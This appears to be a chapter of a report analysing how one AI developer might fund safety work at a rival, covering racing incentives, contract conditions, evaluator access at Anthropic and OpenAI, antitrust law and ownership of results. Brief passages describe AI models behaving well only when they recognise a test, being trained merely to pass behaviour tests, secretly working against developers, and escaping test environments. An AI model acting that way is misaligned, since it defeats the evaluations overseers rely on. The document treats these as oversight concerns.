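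In these calculations, the improvement reaches all three developers. A funder that pays for work at one recipient can expect a similar result only if the other developers can use that work.

Paying one developer to slow down reduces risk less than getting all of them to slow down. If one of the three developers in Gan's model cuts its capability research from 50% to 10%, its two rivals slow only to 46%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 68%. If all three cut to 10%, it falls to 52%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that a believable commitment to caution will slow competitors. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small cut by slowing down if the prize for winning is large relative to what each developer keeps without it, and by speeding up if the prize is small.

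### When safety money makes racing less attractive

The best argument for funding another developer's safety work is that it can make precautions cheaper. Suppose twelve weeks of testing would cost a developer $60 million in delayed sales but prevent only $50 million in expected losses. The developer will skip the tests. If the funder pays for a method that does the same job in six weeks and cuts the cost of the delay to $30 million, the developer will run the tests. Every other developer that adopts the method faces the same lower cost.

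Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that faster safety progress can help competitors restrain themselves. In their model, two firms each choose a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1, while safety advances at a fixed speed *g* below 1. If either firm gets ahead of safety, both face a constant risk of a disaster that would end their profits. The paper also covers risk that grows with how far ahead the firm is. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate *β*.

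When the danger is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms can't sustain an agreement to stay level with safety. When it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, they can, and racing forever is no longer stable. Between those two values, the firms could either sustain the agreement or race forever.

Let *α* be 2, *β* be 1 and the danger be 0.45. If safety advances at half the maximum speed, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so the firms race. If it advances at 0.8 of the maximum, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and restraint becomes stable. Firms that advance no faster than safety now progress almost as fast as they would by racing, so they gain little by taking the risk.

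But making it less dangerous to get ahead of safety has the opposite effect. With *g* at 0.5, lowering the danger from 1.1 to 0.45 makes firms race when they could otherwise have restrained themselves. So a funder might prefer research that lets developers build more capable systems safely, such as a reliable test for deception, over emergency measures that make reckless development a bit less deadly. Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety progress is free and shared by both firms, so they don't show who would pay for it.

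Paying for evaluators could also help, because hidden progress makes restraint harder. If safety advances at half the maximum speed, a firm that secretly races for six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators inside a company could help rivals notice sooner, as long as rivals can learn about the company's progress from them.

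Making a rival safer may also reduce the funder's own incentive to rush. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the idea of enmity to firms and notes that a firm may prefer a rival's win to a disaster. Suppose winning safely is worth 1 to the funder, a safe win by the rival is worth 0.75, and a disaster is worth 0. Rushing would raise the funder's chance of winning from 50% to 60% but lower the chance that its own system is safe from 90% to 85%.

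If the rival's system has a 70% chance of being safe, the funder expects 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.72 from rushing and 0.71 from being careful, so it rushes. If funded work raises the rival's chance to 90%, the funder expects 0.78 from rushing and about 0.79 from being careful, so it no longer needs to rush to stop a dangerous rival from winning. But if the funder minded losing much more, and valued a safe win by the rival at only 0.5, it would rush however safe the rival's system was.

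### Signs that a funder can watch

None of these conclusions rests on data about how AI developers respond to safety funding. The closest evidence comes from experiments showing that performance improves with computing power roughly as Jensen and colleagues assume, but Jensen and colleagues admit that there is far less evidence for safety. Fudenberg and Koh prove their results, and Stafford and colleagues prove their main ones, but these results apply only where their assumptions hold. Gan's percentages are calculated from a scenario. The 75% chance of catastrophe is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan sets the strength of competition so that the developers choose to put 50% of their computing power into capability research. The funder therefore has to watch what the recipient does.

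Release frequency is the easiest thing to check. Suppose the recipient goes from six releases a year to nine after the funding starts, while similar developers go from six to eight. The funding may have caused one release beyond the eight that the recipient would probably have made anyway. If the funded tests cut the risk per release by a quarter, the expected number of accidents still falls by about 16%, since 0.75 × 9/8 ≈ 0.84. The funder should also check whether the recipient now releases models sooner after testing, releases them to more users, or lets them do more without supervision.

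The funder needs to see what share of the recipient's computing power goes to capability research as well as what share goes to safety, because both can rise together. When Gan doubles every developer's safety share from 5% to 10%, the capability research share rises from 50% to 59%, and the share left for customers falls. A funder that saw only the safety share would think the recipient had become more cautious.

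Staff moves may reveal a change before the computing figures do. If the funder pays for twelve new evaluators and the recipient moves eight of its own safety researchers to capability teams, the safety staff has grown by only four, and the funder has in effect paid for eight capability researchers. The funder should also ask where the new evaluators came from. Hiring them from another developer's safety team may just move the shortage there, while hiring them from the recipient's own capability teams could slow its capability work.

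## Setting conditions and checking that they are met

A funder that fears the recipient will move safety staff to other work, or release models faster, can write conditions into the contract. Every condition burdens someone, and one the funder can't check is of little use.

### What each condition secures

The simplest condition is to earmark the money for a specific use, such as the salaries of twelve new evaluators. The funder can check this against the payroll, but earmarking alone doesn't prevent displacement.

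A floor on the recipient's own safety budget, like the maintenance-of-effort rule for American states, can prevent the recipient from cutting its own spending when it receives the funder's money. If the funder in the main example adds $10 million on condition that the recipient keeps spending its usual $20 million, the total rises to $30 million. Both companies gain as much as they would if the funder matched the recipient's spending from the first dollar, so the recipient has no reason to refuse.

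The floor stops the recipient from cutting safety spending in a bad year, and some companies will dislike that restriction. It also gives the recipient a reason to relabel other work as safety work. For example, the salary of an engineer who protects the model from theft could plausibly go in either the safety budget or the ordinary security budget. If the recipient moves $5 million of such salaries into the safety budget, the accounts show $30 million of safety spending when the real figure is $25 million. The contract therefore has to define safety spending, and somebody has to check the accounts.

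Paying in stages limits what the funder can lose. The stated-level deal with an equal split costs the funder $19.6 million, which it could pay in quarterly instalments of $4.9 million, each after a check. If the recipient stops the work in June, it gets nothing more. A rich company can easily wait for its money, but a start-up may not be able to pay the evaluators in the meantime. The recipient also has to trust the funder not to invent an excuse for keeping the last instalment.

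Giving evaluators access mostly helps the funder enforce the other conditions. It also takes up the recipient's staff time and exposes its secrets, which is a serious drawback when the funder is a competitor.

The recipient could also promise not to release an agent until it passes certain tests. This deals with the danger that safer models lead to more releases, and the funder can easily see whether a product is on sale, though not whether the recipient is using it internally. But keeping this promise may cost the recipient more than everything else in the contract. If each week of delay costs the recipient $5 million in sales, a four-week delay costs $20 million, more than the entire payment of $19.6 million.

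### Paying for effort or for results

All these conditions concern what the recipient does. A funder could instead pay for a measured result, such as a year without a serious accident. The recipient probably knows better than the funder how to prevent accidents, and a funder that pays only for effort may get twelve evaluators whose work does little to improve safety.

Accidents are a poor basis for payment because they are rare. In an earlier invented example, a recipient makes 12 releases a year, and better tests lower the chance of a serious accident from 4% to 3% per release. The tests raise the chance of an accident-free year only from 61% to 69%, so a bonus for such a year gives the recipient only a weak reason to run them. If the tests cost $3 million and the recipient cared only about the bonus, the bonus would have to be at least $37 million. The funder would then pay about $26 million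 a year on average to get $3 million worth of tests.

The funder could instead measure something more frequent, such as how often an agent goes beyond its assigned task in a test. But Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on tests of their models' behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on those tests.

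Paying for the score would make this worse. If removing a fault costs $3 million and teaching the model to pass the test costs $500,000, a $5 million bonus rewards both equally, and the recipient will be tempted by the cheaper option. The model might also mislead the evaluators even if nobody at the company intends it to. Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests AI systems for deception, warns that a model could behave well when it recognises a test and differently after release. It argues that evaluators need to look inside the model as well as at its answers.

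It is usually better to pay for effort when the work is open-ended research on deception, and to pay for results when outsiders can confirm them. For example, an evaluator who claims an agent can break out of its test environment can show someone else how to reproduce the escape. A small bonus for each confirmed fault could keep evaluators alert, but a large one might lead them to fill the report with trivial faults.

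### The lowest chance of detection that works

Spending is easier to measure than safety, but a recipient can still lie about it. In the deal described earlier, the funder pays a sum *T* if safety spending reaches $50 million. Complying costs the recipient $11.7 million after subtracting its own benefit, and the funder will pay at most $27.5 million.

A dishonest recipient takes the money and keeps spending $20 million. Let *q* be the probability that the funder finds out and gets its money back. The honest recipient gains *T* − 11.7, while the dishonest one can expect (1 − *q*)*T*. Honesty pays when

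*T* − 11.7 ≥ (1 − *q*)*T*, which means *q* × *T* ≥ 11.7.

Since *T* can't exceed 27.5, *q* has to be at least 11.67/27.49, or about 42%. If the funder is less likely than that to catch cheating, no payment it would be willing to make can keep this recipient honest.

A smaller payment requires better checks.

| Payment ($ million) | Lowest chance of detection that works | Funder's gain if the recipient complies ($ million) |
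|---|---|---|
| 11.7 | 100% | 15.8 |
| 15 | 78% | 12.5 |
| 19.6 (equal split) | 60% | 7.9 |
| 23.3 | 50% | 4.1 |
| 27.5 | 42% | 0 |

A funder that bargains the payment down too far can therefore give the recipient a reason to cheat. At $11.7 million, the recipient gains nothing from honesty and will cheat if it has any chance of going undetected. But a funder with good checks can pay less. Raising the chance of detection from 50% to 60% lowers the smallest payment that keeps the recipient honest by almost $4 million, so the funder should be willing to spend up to that much on better detection.

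The recipient could also cheat by a smaller amount. If it spends $45 million instead of $50 million, it saves $5 million and loses 20 × ln(50/45) = $2.1 million of benefit, for a net gain of $2.9 million. With $19.6 million at stake, a 15% chance of detection is enough to deter this. But a missing $5 million is much easier to hide than a missing $30 million, so the funder may have more trouble preventing small shortfalls than large ones.

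These thresholds assume that the recipient cares only about money. The deal can work with weaker checks if managers would be ashamed to cheat on safety, or if staff would report them.

### Penalties and repeated dealings

A penalty on top of repayment also lowers the threshold. If the recipient has to pay back *T* plus a penalty *P*, it complies when *q*(*T* + *P*) ≥ 11.7. With a payment of $19.6 million and a penalty of $27.1 million, a 25% chance of detection would be enough.

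A court might refuse to enforce a penalty that large. Once the funder has its money back, its only loss is the $7.9 million it expected to gain from the deal. A penalty of $7.9 million looks much easier to defend, and it lowers the required chance of detection from 60% to 42%. A start-up may also be unable to pay a large penalty, in which case the threat won't deter it much.

Repeated deals can deter cheating more than a penalty does. Suppose the two companies renew the deal every year unless the funder catches the recipient cheating, and the recipient values a dollar next year at 90 cents today. The recipient gains $7.9 million from each year of honest dealing, so the future deals are worth 0.9 × 7.9/(1 − 0.9) = $71 million to it now. A recipient that cheats risks losing both this sum and the current $19.6 million, so the chance of detection needed to deter cheating falls to about 13%.

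But AI developers may not look that far ahead. If the recipient values next year's dollar at 50 cents, perhaps because it expects the race to be over soon, the future deals are worth only $7.9 million and the threshold is 42% again.

A known end date is also a problem. If the fifth year is certain to be the last, the recipient has no later deals to lose in that year, so the threshold goes back to 60%. If the funder's checks fall below that threshold, the funder will expect cheating and refuse to pay for the fifth year. The recipient then has no later deal to lose in the fourth year either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. An open-ended deal avoids this problem because no year is known to be the last.

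### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Whether a funder could catch cheating 42% of the time depends on what its evaluators can see. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let outsiders see much more than before. Both had signed the voluntary accord at the White House, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said its own assessments support its commitments under the accord.

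Anthropic gave the deepest access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic said it can't veto METR's findings but can require "narrowly defined" redactions, which METR can question in public.

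SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has a weaker arrangement. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and it needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

METR published its first report from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on November 5. According to the report, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which sounds broader than "narrowly defined". METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on redacted evidence. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

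A funder that is also an AI developer should expect the same treatment. It might learn that the recipient passed without seeing enough to judge whether the recipient deserved to pass.

Still, METR was able to disagree with its host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that Anthropic's models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold by then.

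OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on November 16, and thezvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the company would notice. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It sets its own priorities, but only within that run. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

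Goodfire, which studies what happens inside AI models, is helping OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. thezvi remarks that this looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire is hardly an auditor here, since the main audience for its findings is the researchers it is helping.

Apollo's publication terms show how much the details of an agreement can matter. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it may not ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, and Apollo must send any follow-up on confidential information through OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

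Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that this falls well short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired made a similar complaint. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled outside auditors haggling with OpenAI over small improvements in access even after Altman's promise. A funder would do well to agree on access before it pays, while it can still withhold the money.

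As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. A funder would need that kind of check, because a promise to spend $50 million on safety is also a commitment. An accountant with access to payroll and computing bills could do much of the checking, so it might be easier than the work these evaluators are doing.

The time inspectors spend inside the company also matters. When three outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face attack, they first had two days on site at OpenAI and eventually six, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they left a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. In six days of such work, inspectors might discover that a team of evaluators was missing, but they probably wouldn't find a dozen salaries charged to the wrong budget.

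### Who pays the evaluator

Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they examine or depend on it financially, but Anthropic is paying its own evaluator, Accenture. Accenture is large enough that losing one client might not hurt it much, whereas a small laboratory could depend on a single contract. Nonprofits can also receive something of value from the companies they study. METR said in an older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that AI companies had given it computing credits for its research. Anthropic concedes that there is still no settled way to fund independent evaluation.

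The probability *q* depends on how likely the evaluator is to find a problem and how likely it is to report one it finds. In a hypothetical case, an evaluator paid by the recipient has excellent access and finds 80% of shortfalls, but reports only half of those because it wants another contract. Then *q* is 40%, which is too low for any payment to work.

If the funder pays the evaluator instead, the evaluator has no reason to protect the recipient. But a recipient that distrusts a rival's evaluator will show it less information. If the evaluator finds 50% of shortfalls and reports them all, *q* is 50%, and a payment of $23.3 million is just enough.

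A rival's evaluator might also be too harsh, since bad news about the recipient could bring the funder customers. If it wrongly accuses an honest recipient 15% of the time, honesty raises the recipient's chance of keeping the money by only 35 percentage points, from 50% to 85%. The payment would then have to be at least $11.7 million / 0.35 = $33.4 million. The funder would pay that 85% of the time, for an average of $28.4 million, more than the work is worth to it. False accusations can therefore make a deal unworkable when a fair amount of undetected cheating would not.

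A government is in some ways a better funder than a rival developer, because it would not gain sales from an unfavorable report and can pass laws that require access. But officials may be lenient with a company they regard as a national asset, and they may struggle to hire people who understand the models.

The party that pays the evaluator need not be the one that chooses it. Experts have told Reuters that they worry about Anthropic and OpenAI choosing their own reviewers, according to CNA. A rival funder could pay for an evaluator that both companies accept and ask it to report only whether each condition is met. This would protect the recipient's secrets, but the funder would struggle to tell whether the evaluator had done a good job. Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, favours publishing as much evidence as possible partly because it lets outsiders judge the evaluators.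 Where the evidence has to stay secret, the funder could pay a second evaluator to repeat a sample of the checks.

### Reactor upgrades in return for closure

Governments have tried this kind of bargain with nuclear reactors. After the Soviet Union collapsed, richer countries paid for safety work at Soviet-designed plants they didn't own. They had a selfish reason, because the 1986 Chernobyl disaster had spread radioactive material across Europe.

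Much of the money went through the Nuclear Safety Account, which the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD) set up in 1993 at the G7's request. According to EBRD's *Nuclear Safety Account*, the account paid for urgent improvements at plants in Bulgaria, Lithuania and Russia. It expanded to Ukraine in 1995, first paying for work on unit 3 at Chernobyl, the last reactor still running there. In return, the donors sought commitments to close old reactors. The upgrades were meant to make the reactors safer until they closed, but safer reactors are also easier to justify keeping open.

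Bulgaria closed two of the six units at its Kozloduy plant by 2003 and another two in 2006. Lithuania closed its two reactors at Ignalina, one at the end of 2004 and the other at the end of 2009. These closures came about ten to sixteen years after the account began. Novinite, a Bulgarian news agency, attributes them to agreements the countries made to join the European Union (EU). The upgrade money may have helped, but the prospect of EU membership probably mattered much more.

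The donors could easily get a high *q* in the inequality *q* × *T* ≥ 11.7, because it is hard to hide whether a nuclear reactor is running. *T* was harder, because closing a power station costs a country a lot and the donors needed something equally large to offer or withhold. EU membership was large enough. Russia got upgrades from the same account, but it wasn't joining the EU, so the donors had no comparable leverage over it.

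The countries that closed reactors also received compensation. A separate fund for Ignalina had received more than €841 million by the end of 2023, according to the EBRD's *Ignalina photo gallery*. The fund paid for dismantling the plant and for other energy projects, such as new boiler stations. IISD (2011), a research institute, describes a similar fund for Kozloduy as compensation for the closures and reports that the EBRD signed €73.8 million of grants from it in one day. For comparison, one EU contribution to the Nuclear Safety Account was €19 million (Sconosciuto, *EBRD nuclear safety work gets boost from European Union*).

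Lenders to Ukraine were stricter about when they would pay. They planned a $1.48 billion project to replace the electricity lost from Chernobyl, including $215 million from the EBRD. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the EBRD's conditions included confirmation that Chernobyl had closed permanently. The last reactor there shut down in December 2000. A lender that waits for the closure before releasing its money doesn't have to recover money from a government that has already spent it.

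An AI funder could face the same problem if it paid for better safeguards on a dangerous model in return for the recipient's promise to retire it in two years. By then the model would be safer and perhaps more profitable, which would give the recipient good reasons to keep it. The funder should hold back most of the money until the model is retired, and the final payment has to be large enough to make up for the lost sales.

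### What competition law allows

A competitor that pays a company to withdraw a product may be breaking the law, although a government can ask the company to do the same thing. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) covers US law as of March 2026. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever their benefits. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

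A contract to pay for evaluators at a rival would probably fall under the rule of reason, because it adds to the recipient's work without reducing what is sold. A commitment to delay a release is much riskier. Felstead notes that a joint pause in development could easily look like a restriction on output, which the Sherman Act was meant to prevent. The funder also stands to profit from the delay, since some of the recipient's customers may buy the funder's product while they wait. That would make it hard for a court to tell a payment for safety from a payment to keep a competitor out of the market.

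The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection from antitrust liability. Courts must judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason, which weighs their benefits against their harm to competition, and companies that lose a case pay actual damages instead of triple damages. Two developers could plausibly use this protection for a shared programme of safety tests. But the act excludes agreements that restrict output, so it wouldn't cover a promise to delay a release.

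Companies also have little official guidance. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and Felstead was still calling for new ones in March 2026. A cautious funder can ask the Justice Department to review a proposal before signing it. Felstead considers this procedure onerous, but it is probably worth the trouble for a contract of tens of millions of dollars, especially now that a lawsuit accuses four developers of agreeing to slow down.

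Access conditions also carry an antitrust risk, because evaluators might pass on prices or launch dates that would help the companies avoid competing. When OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, they used only models that were already public, and Felstead suggests this may have been for fear of regulators. The risk would be smaller if the evaluator gave the funder only safety results. Under an existing law, antitrust rules don't apply to sharing information about cybersecurity threats. That exemption might cover a warning that an agent breaks into servers, but Felstead thinks Congress should add an explicit one for AI.

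The recipient can set its own rule about when to release models, because a decision it makes alone isn't an agreement. That protection weakens once a rival pays for the rule. Felstead raises a similar doubt about OpenAI's promise, in its charter, to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that gets close to building AGI first. OpenAI might be able to stop competing unilaterally, but it would presumably need the other project's consent to assist it.

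A rival funder should therefore pay for evaluators and tests, and leave delays to a government, which doesn't sell a competing product.

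## Deciding who owns and may use the results

A contract that pays for evaluators and tests at a rival must also specify who owns the results. If the recipient's staff invent a method for detecting deception, the funder may want the right to use it, sell it or keep it from other developers. Granting these rights can persuade a funder to pay for work it would otherwise refuse, but it also stops some people from using the results.

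### Six arrangements

The main options differ in who may use the result and what the funder gets from it.

| Terms | Who may use the result | What the funder gets |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient owns it | The recipient and anyone it chooses | Nothing to reuse, unless the recipient agrees later |
| Recipient owns it, funder has a licence | Both companies and anyone the recipient chooses | Use in its own products |
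| Joint ownership | Others only if both companies agree | Use in its own products and a veto |
| Funder owns it | The funder and anyone it chooses | Use, licence fees and a possible lead over rivals |
| Delayed publication | Both companies at first, then everybody | Use and a temporary lead |
| Open publication | Everybody | Use in its own products |

A licence is permission to use something that someone else owns. A funder that just wants to run the recipient's tests on its own agents needs only a licence. Ownership also lets the funder charge other developers for access or deny them access, so it captures more of the spillover and will pay more for the work.

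Some benefits reach the funder no matter who owns the result. If a safeguard on the recipient's model makes a disaster less likely, the funder is safer even if it never sees the safeguard, and owning it would add no further protection. An owner also couldn't charge the public for the lower risk. Ownership matters only if other developers could install the same safeguard, because the owner decides whether they may.

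### When a licence rescues a project

Project C, the hypothetical method for detecting deception, would cost $10 million to develop and is worth $3 million to the recipient, $4 million to the funder and $18 million to third parties. If the two companies have to publish the method, they won't develop it, because it would cost $3 million more than it is worth to them.

Suppose the funder may license the method instead. It collects $5 million in fees from third parties, but the fees deter some developers from using the method, which loses $6 million of benefit. The funder now gets 4 + 5 = $9 million, so it will pay the $7 million that the recipient won't. The total benefit to all parties is 3 + 4 + (18 − 6) = $19 million, and subtracting the $10 million cost leaves a net gain of $9 million. The fee payments don't change this total because they only move money from third parties to the funder.

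Project B, a set of tests for agents, also costs $10 million. It is worth $6 million to the recipient, $5 million to the funder and $4 million to third parties. The two companies will pay for it even on open terms, because their combined benefit is $11 million. If the funder could license the tests, it might collect $1 million but deter use worth $2 million.

| Project and terms | Funder's gain ($ million) | Third parties' gain | Net value to everybody |
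|---|---|---|---|
| C, open, no other funder | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C, licensed | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| C, open, third parties pay the missing 3 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| B, open | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| B, licensed | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The licence adds $9 million in project C and loses $2 million in project B. The funder gains from a licence in both cases, so it has a reason to claim every project is like C.

In general, let *R* be what the project is worth to the recipient, *F* what it is worth to the funder on open terms, and *L* the licence fees. A licence makes the difference between doing a $10 million project and not doing it only when

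*R* + *F* < 10 ≤ *R* + *F* + *L*.

The companies should therefore restrict use only where a worthwhile project would go unfunded on open terms. Projects that need restrictions to get funded are usually worthwhile, because third parties won't pay more in fees than the results are worth to them. The exception is a project that harms somebody, like the joint system that drove fraudsters to smaller developers.

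It may be unclear whether a project on open terms would go unfunded, because a government or a group of developers might still contribute. If they do so with probability *p*, holding out for open terms in project C adds 15*p* on average, compared with 9 for a licence now. Open terms are better when *p* is above 60%, provided that nothing is lost by waiting.

### Restricting as little as possible

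The funder in project C needs only $3 million from third parties to break even, so its licence could exclude fewer of them. Suppose five large developers would each get $2.4 million of value from the method, and thirty small ones would each get between almost nothing and $400,000, for a total of $6 million. The large ones bargain the fee down to $1 million each. The funder won't lower the fee enough to attract the small ones, because a single fee below $400,000 would bring in only about $4 million. But it could let the small ones use the method free and still collect $5 million from the large ones. The project would then add the full $15 million.

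A recipient or a government that contributes to the project could demand this as a condition. The main difficulty is deciding which developers count as small, since a large one could try to get the method through a small partner.

Delayed publication is simpler because it requires no negotiations with licensees. Suppose the benefits of project C arrive evenly over five years, so third parties get $3.6 million a year, and that sharing exclusive use of the method with the recipient would earn the funder $2 million a year at other developers' expense. The funder then needs an 18-month head start to make up the missing $3 million. Third parties lose $5.4 million in benefits during that time, so the project adds 15 − 5.4 = $9.6 million, slightly more than with the original licence.

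Both calculations may understate the loss from restricting safety work. When a developer decides whether to buy a licence, it considers what the method is worth to itself and ignores most of the harm its agents could do to others, which is also why it spends too little on safety. Some of that harm could fall on the funder if a scandal at a developer without a licence frightened the funder's customers. The funder therefore has some reason to charge less for licences to safety methods than for licences to other technology.

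### What happened to Celera's genes

The numbers for lost use are invented, but there is good evidence about a similar restriction in genetics. In the late 1990s two groups raced to sequence the human genome, or read the order of the chemical letters in human DNA. The public Human Genome Project posted its data on an open website within 24 hours. Celera, a private company, released a draft in 2001 but required companies to negotiate a licence before using its data commercially. The restriction covered about 1,700 genes that the public project hadn't yet sequenced, though it was publicly known that the project would finish them by 2003. Drug companies still paid Celera $5 million to $15 million a year for access because they didn't want to wait.

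*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2013) found that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20% to 30%. Between 2001 and 2009, scientists published an average of 1.2 papers per Celera gene and 2.1 per non-Celera gene sequenced in 2001. By 2009, laboratories offered diagnostic tests using 3.0% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others.

This comparison exaggerates the effect, because the public project had first gone after genes that doctors already knew to be important. Williams therefore also compared Celera genes with one another. The public project released 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003, and the amount of earlier research on a gene didn't predict which year it was released. Scientists soon published papers on both groups at similar rates, but they still knew less about what the genes released in 2003 do when the data ended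 in 2009. The results are consistent with an extra year of restriction permanently setting research back by a year, so even a short delay in publishing a safety method could do lasting harm.

Celera's terms caused problems besides the fees. Celera let academics use its data free for non-commercial research, yet one scientist told Williams she wasn't sure whether the contract let her share the data with her own graduate students. A company that wanted a licence had to describe its product idea to Celera, which was developing its own products and could have copied the idea. A small AI developer that had to explain its agent to a larger rival to license a safety method would also worry about being copied.

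Celera's restrictions came from contracts, which an AI funder could also use to control results it can't patent. Most of Celera's patent applications failed, and in 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled that natural DNA can't be patented, according to *Intellectual property issues for open science practices in genomic-related health research*.

In project C the licence deters a third of outside use, measured by value, slightly more than the 20% to 30% that Williams estimated. The comparison is rough because scientists who avoided Celera's genes may have studied other genes instead, in which case less research was lost overall. Williams also doesn't judge whether Celera's entry left the world better off. The prospect of selling restricted data may have led Celera to enter, and its entry may have sped up sequencing, much as a licence gets project C done.

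Williams suggests that a lump-sum reward might have been better than the restrictions. For example, a government could have bought Celera's rights and released the genes. In project C, a government that waited until the method existed would have to pay the funder about $5 million for lost fees. If it offered money before the work began, $3 million would be enough, but it would have to believe that the funder wouldn't go ahead otherwise.

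According to *Fellowships, Grants, & Awards*, the US National Institutes of Health, which fund much medical research, accept intellectual property in discoveries associated with useful products but encourage the free release of research tools, especially when commercial gain is remote. By that standard, a funder could own a safeguard for AI shopping agents, but a method for detecting deception in any model should be freely released.

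### Who should have control

Ownership can also affect how hard people work on a project. A contract can't describe every choice that makes research good, so the two sides often have to bargain over the value of the result once it exists. The owner can threaten to stop the other side from using it. Anyone who expects to do badly in this bargaining will put less into the work.

*The Management of Innovation* (Aghion and Tirole, 1994) applies this idea to a research unit working on an invention for a customer. Suppose the unit can produce an invention worth $6 million with ordinary effort, or one worth $10 million with extra effort that costs it $1 million (these numbers are made up). If the customer owns the result, it can take the invention without paying more, so the unit doesn't make the extra effort. If the unit owns the result and they split the value equally, the extra effort raises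 the unit's share from $3 million to $5 million, so the unit makes it. Together they then gain $9 million after the cost of the effort, instead of $6 million.

But the customer gets $5 million if the unit owns the invention and $6 million if the customer owns it. The customer will therefore give up ownership only if the unit pays it at least $1 million, which a unit without cash can't do. *The Management of Innovation: Experimental Evidence* (2017) tested the theory on 576 people. Ownership affected investment and the division of revenue as predicted, but letting the two sides communicate made customers' reluctance to give up ownership less of a problem.

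A frontier developer receiving funding has plenty of cash, so this theory favours letting it own the result when its effort matters most. A start-up might have to accept a funder's demand for ownership even though its researchers would then try less hard. Aghion and Tirole also offer an explanation for shop rights, which let an employer use an employee's invention without owning it. A licence similarly lets the funder reuse the tests while the recipient still profits from selling them. The theory fits less well when the funder is a competitor because, unlike a customer who wants a good invention, a competitor may prefer that nobody uses it.

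*Government Versus Private Ownership of Public Goods* (Besley and Ghatak, 2001) concludes that the party that values a public good most should own it, even if the other party does all the work. In the paper's example, a government can improve a school at a cost of 2. The improvement is worth 1 to the government and 5 to an educational charity, and no contract can specify the school's quality.

If the government owns the school, it will keep the improvement whether or not the charity pays, so the charity gets its benefit of 5 for free. The government would lose 1, so it doesn't invest. If the charity owns the school but needs the government's help to finish the improvement, neither gets anything unless they agree. They split the total benefit of 6 equally, and the government invests because it gains 3 − 2 = 1.

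More generally, let *v* be the investor's value for each unit of improvement and *w* the other party's. Let *b* be the improvement if they cooperate, and *B* the improvement that would survive a quarrel. Before subtracting its costs, the investor gets

½[(*v* + *w*)*b* − (*w* − *v*)*B*].

With *v* = 1, *w* = 5 and *b* = 1, this is 1 if the government owns the school (*B* = 1) and 3 if the charity owns it (*B* = 0). It helps for the charity to own the school because the charity then gets less benefit without paying.

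Joint ownership can work even better. If the charity could complete half of the improvement alone, *B* would be 0.5 and the government would get 2, which only covers its cost. If joint ownership lets either side stop the project, *B* is zero again and the government gets 3. Joint ownership is most useful when the party that cares less does most of the work.

A recipient that values a safety method at 1 while the funder values it at 5 is in a similar position to the government in this example, but the funder probably should not own the method if it is a competitor. Besley and Ghatak found that the investor should own a project when enough of the benefit is private, and the benefit of a safety method is partly private if the method wins customers. They also found that their result can fail when the two sides want different designs, and each developer would prefer a test on which its own agent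 does well.

The charity's ownership also has to be hard to undo. Once the government has invested, the charity would rather hand back the school and enjoy 5 for free than bargain for 3. A government that expects this won't invest. The rights to a safety method are easier to hand back than a school, because a funder can return them with a short letter.

The evidence for the theory is also mixed. *Optimal Ownership of Public Goods Reconsidered* found that the result still holds under a different assumption about bargaining, namely that a party's alternative to a deal affects the split only if it beats what that party would otherwise get. But an experiment by Kusterer and Schmitz with 480 people cast some doubt on how robust the result is.

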